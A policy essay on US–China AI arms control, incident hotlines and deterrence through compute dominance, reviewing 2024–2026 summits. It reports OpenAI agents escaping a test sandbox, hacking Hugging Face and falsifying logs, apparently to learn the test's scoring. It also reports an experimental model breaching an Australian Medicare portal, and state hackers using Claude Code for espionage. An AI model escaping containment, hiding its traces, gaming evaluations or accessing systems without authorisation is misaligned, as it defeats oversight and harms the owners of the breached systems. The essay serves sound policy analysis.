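# US–China AI arms control and the case for deterrence through compute and model dominance

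## What is being proposed and why AI is hard to treat as a weapon

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and each government fears what the other might do with the technology. There are two competing proposals for how the United States should handle that danger. One is arms control, an agreement between rivals that limits what they may build, hold or use. The other is compute and model dominance, which means leading in chips, data centres and the most capable models by enough to shape a rival's choices. Those who prefer dominance argue that a lead, unlike a treaty, works even if Beijing does not cooperate or keep its word.

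In autumn 2026 the US government was pursuing both AI arms control and AI dominance. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments had already agreed to exchange views on AI risks and to open an incident channel, a direct line for warning or questioning each other about serious AI events. But Trump said in September that he hesitated to add new guardrails (rules or safety measures that reduce danger without capping capability) because he wanted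 to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent told CNBC that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right, because the leading country can keep a person in charge of attacks without giving up any chips or models. But a cap on the size of new models would set it back considerably. Whether it can negotiate and keep its lead therefore depends on which agreement is proposed.

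Opinions differ more outside the two governments. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist and chip entrepreneur Michael Hochberg oppose any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they predict that Beijing would cheat while American law held American companies to the terms. In September, the Russian state outlet Sputnik cited Chinese experts who see both the American camp that wants to slow down and the one that wants to race as seeking to contain China (*US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met in May, scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

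### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. To make one, a company links thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks on an enormous body of data. This training run gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Engineers call the computing power it uses "compute" and measure the run's size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run many instances of the model at once on different tasks.

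Training a model takes far more compute than using it for any one task, so the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider compute a good point of control before the weights exist and a much weaker one afterwards. Weights are also easy to copy and share. Those of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempt to limit access. As 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, most of the leading Chinese developers deliberately release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. Governments cannot recall these models once they are released.

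Chips still matter once the weights exist, though. Running a single copy takes little hardware, but an intelligence agency that wants thousands of copies searching for software flaws at once needs enough for all of them, as does a company with millions of customers. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said that training, experiments and deployment all depend on vast quantities of advanced compute.

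Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the field into compute, models and applications, and the division helps to show where the military purpose comes in. It comes in late. The chips have no uniform on, and neither do the weights. In earlier testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) described the same foundation models as the future basis of scientific discovery, advanced manufacturing and military cyber operations. Dodge and Hochberg give a homelier version: within a single day the same model might prepare a lawyer's brief, compose emails that trick people out of their passwords and help a biologist to design a protein, and an inspector who counted the equipment would find nothing changed. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this example.)

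There has already been a real case in espionage, which Dodge and Hochberg also recount. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. For most of this work, the group used an American commercial product instead of building its own cyberweapon.

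The scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large and immobile and has one purpose. A fermenter is harder to judge because it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* places AI uneasily between the two. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a cluster of thousands of chips because it draws power and needs cooling. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and these uses look the same in a satellite picture of the roof.

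Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and write that a ban on all military AI would resemble an agreement among nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. Those states did, however, write rules for particular industrial products, such as submarines, poison gas and exploding bullets. Many of the rules failed. The law required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, for example, which exposed them to the ships' guns. Difficulty in defining the weapon was seldom the problem. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that limits on some narrow military uses of AI may be feasible.

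Dodge and Hochberg draw the harsher conclusion that counting and capping AI is a category error. In their view, computing time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, so the United States should instead withhold chokepoints, the inputs that few suppliers control, such as the lithography machines that print advanced chips. There is some tension in this, because chips that are physical enough to withhold can also be counted, at least in part. A better reason to prefer withholding chips is that it doesn't require Beijing's consent, as counting them inside China would.

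### Four levels of agreement

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as agreements on the research, production, fielding or employment of weapons, whether legally binding or not. A Cold War example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. To verify an agreement, each party gathers and judges evidence on whether the other is keeping it. Each side relied on its own intelligence to verify the missile treaty. Intelligence gathered from a distance was not enough to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did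 not cover underground tests.

Proposals for AI range from conversation to caps, and it helps to sort them by how much they ask of a government:

1. exchanging views on risks and safety practice;
2. warning each other of incidents;
3. rules of conduct, such as human control over weapons;
4. limits on compute or capability.

**Exchanging views** requires officials who understand the technology and a decision about what they may disclose. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that such a conversation about risk was the low-hanging fruit. It is easy because it commits neither side to anything, but that also limits what it can achieve.

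**Warning of incidents** requires a way for governments to learn of incidents as well as a phone line between them, because private companies run the models. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. The threshold would be hard to define. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder who commented for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

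**Rules of conduct** bind a government's own forces, so the government must turn its promise into orders and training. The promise Bessent described covers any "major military operation", but it does not define which operations are major or what the human has to do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation every few seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. The leaders issued no written text of the rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Even a written text would not let outsiders see whether an army was following the rule. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, a "smart" weapon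 can look just like a "dumb" one, and an army could change the software after inspectors left.

**Limits on compute or capability** ask by far the most. War on the Rocks works through a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and may not carry out such a run unless it is declared and monitored. For this to work:

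- Each country would need a law that binds laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters.
- Those companies would have to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter unnoticed.
- A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and would ask for access when the two did not match.
- The parties would settle beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it.

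Even this agreement would only provide warning, since both countries could keep building larger models. A true cap would forbid training runs above the threshold. It would need the same mechanisms, and both countries would have to be willing to stop.

The term "arms control" causes some confusion. Under Lamberth and Scharre's definition, a rule on human control counts because it restricts how armies use a weapon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution evidently meant something bigger when he called "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future, since he said it on the eve of talks he expected to go ahead. Dodge and Hochberg distrust AI governance frameworks of every sort, but their argument about counting and capping applies to limits and has little force against an incident channel.

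### Two kinds of deterrence

A government can also try to deter an attack without any agreement. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in return. During the Cold War, each superpower expected that a nuclear attack on the other would bring a nuclear attack on itself. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A bank that buys a better vault deters burglars this way without threatening them.

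When Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against hostile models, he is mostly describing deterrence by denial. Better models would find and repair weak points in American networks before an attacker reached them. A lead could also support deterrence by punishment if it gave Washington more damaging ways to strike back. Supporters of American strength add that it can restrain countries that are not enemies. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* credits American protection, more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with persuading most allies not to build nuclear weapons. That is an opinion column's interpretation, and the two causes are hard to separate because the allies had both.

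### Three different dangers

Arguments about AI treaties and technological leads often conflate dangers that have little in common. One is a deliberate attack by the rival country. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials have suspected that entities in China could use advanced American models against critical US infrastructure, and that China's leaders have a similar fear about their own networks. He describes both governments as moving to restrict who may use the most capable models.

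Another is **misuse by third parties**, such as criminals, terrorists or other states. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations at the leaders' meeting in May discussed a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In September Anthropic published five case studies of people who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026).

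Harm can also come from **accidents and loss of control**, which nobody intends. VOA reports that in 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

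A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for another. Threats of retaliation can restrain a government, but they may not deter a terrorist group, and an AI agent that has escaped from a test has no cities to retaliate against. A rule that keeps humans in charge of military operations does not constrain a criminal with a downloaded model. An incident channel helps after an accident but is close to useless against a deliberate attack, because the attacker can lie. A limit on new training runs could slow the arrival of more dangerous models but would not affect those already released.

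A lead in AI would also help against some risks more than others. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column that argues against panic about China, says it is crucial that American cyber defenders get the latest AI tools before hackers do. It adds that "other risks need other approaches": someone who released a germ designed with AI would have the advantage of striking first, and a runaway system in the world's networks would be hard to remove. A lead may even increase the danger of accidents if the leading country's laboratories run the most capable and least understood systems.

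One danger can also lead to another. Lamberth and Scharre write that early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities for fear that Britain would reply in kind. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler abandoned his restraint and answered with the Blitz. The researcher Christopher LaRoche sees a similar problem today. He wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

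## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The AI commitments that the United States and China had made by late November 2026 do not limit either country's chips, training runs or models. Most of the record consists of each government's own statements about the same meetings, and their wording sometimes differs in important ways.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, American officials emphasised safety and the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials called for global rules made through the United Nations and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips. The Americans did not intend to negotiate over those controls.

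Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the one substantive result of the Biden years. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

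The Lima sentence is narrow, which is probably why the two leaders could agree on it. Neither gave up a weapon or a programme, and neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. But they did not define control. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an incoming attack, and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. The sentence also gives neither government a way to check what the other has built into its command system.

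### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi repeated in September and November.

On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol, particularly to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Guo did not mention a protocol in the remarks that TAG24 quotes. For now the protocol looks more like an American aim than a shared commitment, although Xi later called for joint action against misuse.

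The timing was awkward because the Trump administration had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. But cyberattacks had become an obvious subject for the two governments to discuss after Anthropic withheld a powerful new model, Mythos, from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

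Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, expected that "the topics to be discussed this time might be broader" than in 2024. His examples were mild, such as comparing how each country manages the effects of AI on youth employment. He also suggested leaving the export of high-end chips to separate meetings, which "may help create a better atmosphere for talks". That is sensible advice after Geneva, though following it would be a bigger concession for Beijing than for Washington, since the complaint about chips is Beijing's.

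Scholars at Fudan University wrote that the summit had helped to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford University, gave a more guarded assessment, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, and Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning it. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators took this as a sign that Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The May agreement weakens this explanation because it came two months before the conference.

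The weekend before Xi's state visit, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). National security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva, but now Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was in charge while also negotiating tariffs with the same counterparts. This gives AI regular attention from a senior official, but a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

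Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American text on the outcome is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet that appeared late on the final night. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its list of results. On the Chinese side, the state news agency published a four-sentence report the next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The same points belong to an eight-point consensus that China's foreign ministry announced, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

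| Point | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
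| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Left undefined | What counts as an incident, when to give warning, who takes part | The same |

The two governments describe the purpose and the channel in almost the same words, so they probably worked from agreed language. They differ on what to call the technology. According to the fact sheet, the leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept using its own. The name doesn't affect anyone's safety, but the episode is a reason to be careful with official accounts of what was agreed, because the US government recorded as an agreement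 something the Chinese government described as a courtesy.

The date raises a smaller question, because "by November" would allow an earlier exchange and "in November" would not. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. On that reading, a brief conversation between Trump and Xi could count as the next exchange, even if no engineers attended.

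The channel has the larger gaps. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what kind of notice each government would give. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both knew what a missile launch was, so the comparison some people have made between the channel and the "red telephone" is imperfect.

The fact sheet is more specific about trade than about AI. The AI items contain one date and no quantities. Under the trade items, China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and the two countries agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A separate item on arms control does not mention AI and records only that Trump "advocated for" negotiations among the United States, Russia and China.

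Chinese officials also claimed one result that is not among the American AI items. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) says Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". By the end of the visit, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, was presenting this as agreed by the two leaders, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The proposal fits the protocol that Bessent had described in May, so Washington may well not object. Neither government has explained what joint prevention would involve, and it could range from a shared warning about a criminal group to common rules on who may use the most capable models.

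The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work is separate from the AI channel, although the governments might well need both in a serious incident.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. His reason, given in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

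### New York and Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He called it "new", as he and Guo had in effect done in May and the fact sheet had done in September. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also gave some details missing from the September texts. The channel would carry prompt warnings of "serious" incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test new models ahead of release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

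Bessent used the word "expect" in that passage, so he was announcing an intention. He then cautioned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier, but the two leaders held hands, embraced briefly and made warm opening remarks. Xi said he and Trump had looked together for a way for two such large powers to coexist. Trump discussed Iran, energy and farm exports. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and said, "Both sides may want to pick something relatively easy to start."

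The news on AI came from Bessent the next day. He told CNBC what the leaders had agreed about military decisions, and a Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

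These rules differ. Requiring a human to take part in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule that covers only the launch of a major operation would let an officer approve an offensive in the morning and leave a thousand drones to pick targets for the rest of the day. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have weighed each word, but there is no written text to show which version the leaders meant.

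The standard is also weaker than the one from Lima. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over one decision, whereas Bessent spoke of human involvement in many, which can amount to little more than routine approval.

Xi plausibly agreed to something of this kind, since he said publicly in September that "AI must be kept under human control". That statement covers all AI and does not mention armed forces or operations, so it supports the general idea but none of Bessent's three versions in particular. After the confusion over "super intelligence", an American summary of what Xi accepted warrants some caution until a Chinese text repeats it.

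It is harder to tell whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Experts who spoke to VOA had set a modest test for it, a first exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each government's view of the risks. In the CNBC remarks reported by Reuters, Bessent discussed the military rule, chips and trade but mentioned neither such an exchange nor a working channel. The two sides kept the date if the leaders' conversation counts as the "next exchange", but evidence that specialists met in November to share information is missing.

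Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade at the same May summit that produced the AI dialogue. According to Ng, the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group planned to meet soon. The trade negotiators had tariffs to cut and exporters waiting for the result, while no similar group is waiting for results from the AI dialogue.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will apparently use that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

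### What Washington says it wants

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, Berkowitz reports. After the September summit, he said the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News, and he has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

Within those limits, Bessent has said he wants three things from Beijing: help keeping powerful models from non-state actors, early warning of serious incidents, and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. He presents this as risk management alongside competition, and says the two countries should show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". On trade he wants to "de-risk, not to decouple", and he defends the limits on chips in the same interviews where he praises the dialogue.

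The position is coherent up to a point, since nothing on Bessent's list would slow an American laboratory. But Washington is asking China to be candid about accidents and testing while trying to keep Chinese developers short of the best chips. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether reporting an accident would be used to argue for tighter controls.

### What Beijing says it wants

Xi, by contrast, emphasised cooperation at the White House in September, saying that the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more" and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He did not mention chips there, but the second remark seems clearly to be a criticism of export controls. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

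Beijing also wants rules that go beyond the two countries. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, it favoured governance through the United Nations, open-source development and help for poorer countries that lack computing power and skills. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested basing it in Shanghai. When Guo confirmed the bilateral dialogue in May 2026, he likewise said that AI should serve "the common well-being of the international community".

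China's support for a Shanghai-based body is partly idealistic, but the body would also give China a large part in setting standards. Chinese companies already offer open-weight models to the countries that would join. Washington prefers to deal with Beijing alone. A dialogue between the two governments suits both for now because it leaves global rules aside.

In his September remarks, Xi spoke of developing AI "for the positive and for good" and keeping it under human control, but he did not mention slowing down. Some Chinese experts see American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China. Their suspicion is understandable, because a pause would favor the country in front unless it lasted only long enough for the other to catch up.

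Sun said that the effects of AI on "states, societies, or businesses" were too significant for competition to rule out an exchange of experience. That reasoning applies whichever country is ahead. It supports talks, which are most of what the two governments have agreed to.

### Where each commitment stands

The table uses the four levels of agreement from the previous section. "Defined" means an outsider could recognise a breach from the published text. None of the commitments is a treaty.

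| Commitment | Level | Binding? | Defined? | In operation by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Exchanging views | No | No | Officials met once, in May 2024 |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Rules of conduct | No, a statement by two leaders | Partly: it names the decision but not what control requires | Outsiders cannot tell |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Exchanging views | No | Only its general purpose | Partly: officials discussed AI in September, but a separate November round is unconfirmed |
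| Protocol on non-state actors, May 2026 | Rules of conduct, if adopted | No | No | Not shown: Bessent announced it as a plan |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warning of incidents | No | No | Not shown: on 10 November Bessent described it as still being set up |
| Joint prevention of misuse, September 2026 | Rules of conduct | No, and only the Chinese account calls it agreed | No | Not shown |
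| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Exchanging views | No, an American expectation | In outline | Not shown |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Rules of conduct | No, and the leaders issued no written text | No: Bessent gave three versions | Outsiders cannot tell |
| None announced | Limits on compute or capability | – | – | – |

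## Agreements that need little or no inspection

Two governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if neither would gain by cheating, or if cheating would soon be discovered. Warning the other side about an accident can benefit the government that gives the warning. If an American AI agent strays into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington has a reason to tell Beijing before Beijing decides that it is under attack, even if Beijing would never return the favour. Rules for ships at sea work because crews can see breaches for themselves, such as a foreign destroyer cutting across their bow.

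Such agreements need not be treaties. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to have had little effect on whether arms agreements succeeded, and that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have no formal inspections. Fear of retaliation in kind has mattered more. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But a government can only retaliate against violations it detects. It knows at once when a call goes unanswered, and it often learns eventually that a trade secret was stolen, but it can't tell how long another country's officer thought before approving a strike.

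### How a warning would travel

If an American company's AI agent breaks into a computer system in China without being told to, many steps have to succeed before Beijing hears of it through the incident channel.

The company has to notice that an agent has misbehaved. Laboratories run enormous numbers of agents, and the one that misbehaves may be in a training run that no customer sees. The agent may also have falsified the records.

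The company then has to tell its own government. Triolo's condition that each country must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents matters most at this step, because a company that reports its own incident invites lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. They would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long.

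An official must next decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on, and specialists disagree about where to draw the line. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Elmgren and Koh want to reserve urgent notices for events that endanger life or property and require a large-scale response. A low threshold would overwhelm the office with trivial reports, but if the threshold is high, the two sides might hardly ever use the channel, and their staff would not know each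 other when a crisis came.

Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Elmgren and Koh would not use the channel for attacks that one state blames on the other. But in the first hours, when a message would help most, the victim may not know which kind of event it is facing.

Someone also needs the authority to send the message. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests American models before release, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that these bureaucracies' limited capacity may hold the dialogue back sooner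 than strategic mistrust does. A warning could be delayed while agencies argue over who is responsible for it. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should reach both leaders quickly, so the office would need a way to bypass its own superiors.

Finally, the other government has to check the message and answer it. It will wonder whether "accident" is a cover story, so its engineers would want to compare the times, network addresses and commands involved with their own records. The sender may hesitate to share these details because they could expose how its model works. The reply might also reveal what the victim had failed to detect. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

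### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, going well beyond what their operators intended. Early reports, such as Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, described a single rogue agent, but investigators later found hundreds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

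A government could pass on a false denial over a hotline if an AI company has not yet discovered what its own agents did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If the American government had asked OpenAI for an explanation between the 16th and the 20th, the company might have honestly denied responsibility. Had the victim been a Chinese state bank, Washington could have passed that denial to Beijing and then had to withdraw it. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, treats the incident as a reason for steadier communication between the two countries.

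The second case is better documented. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which Services Australia runs. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

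| What happened (Australian time) | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in California) | – |
| OpenAI has the breach in its internal records | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | about 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber agency and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
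| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI took 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, to email the Australian agency about the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes. OpenAI had a much better opportunity nine days earlier, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do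 better for Australia* (2026).

A direct line between Washington and Canberra would have saved little of this time, because about twelve of the thirteen weeks passed inside the company before any government knew. A US–China channel would therefore depend on laws in both countries requiring laboratories to search their records promptly and report what they find, including from models they never meant to release. The receiving government would also need staff on duty at all hours who could recognise a genuine message.

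The messages would also have to allow for mistakes. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. But the company later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. Australia could treat the change as a correction, but Chinese officials would be more likely to conclude that the Americans had lied. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree beforehand to label first reports as provisional and to follow them with the underlying evidence.

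It is unclear whether the Medicare breach would have qualified for a warning. It meets Triolo's trigger but not Chan's, and Services Australia rated it "low impact". OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian agencies, some of which involved only downloading statistics that were apparently already public.

A government gains much less from confessing to an intrusion the victim has not noticed than to one the victim is about to discover. Australia's systems had not detected the OpenAI agent's intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an investigation into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An intelligence service might prefer to keep quiet about a hole in a Chinese government server that an American agent had just found. The incentive to warn is strongest for conspicuous accidents that could provoke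 retaliation. Warnings would also do the most good in those cases, so the channel could be worth having even if both governments kept undetected intrusions to themselves.

### What earlier hotlines achieved

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them how slowly diplomats communicated. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet ambassador sent his messages through a telegraph runner and could only hope that he would not stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two governments agreed to use it to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, which gave it a defined purpose. Ruhl concedes that its value is hard to measure, because most of the messages are secret and nobody can know how the crises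 would have gone without it.

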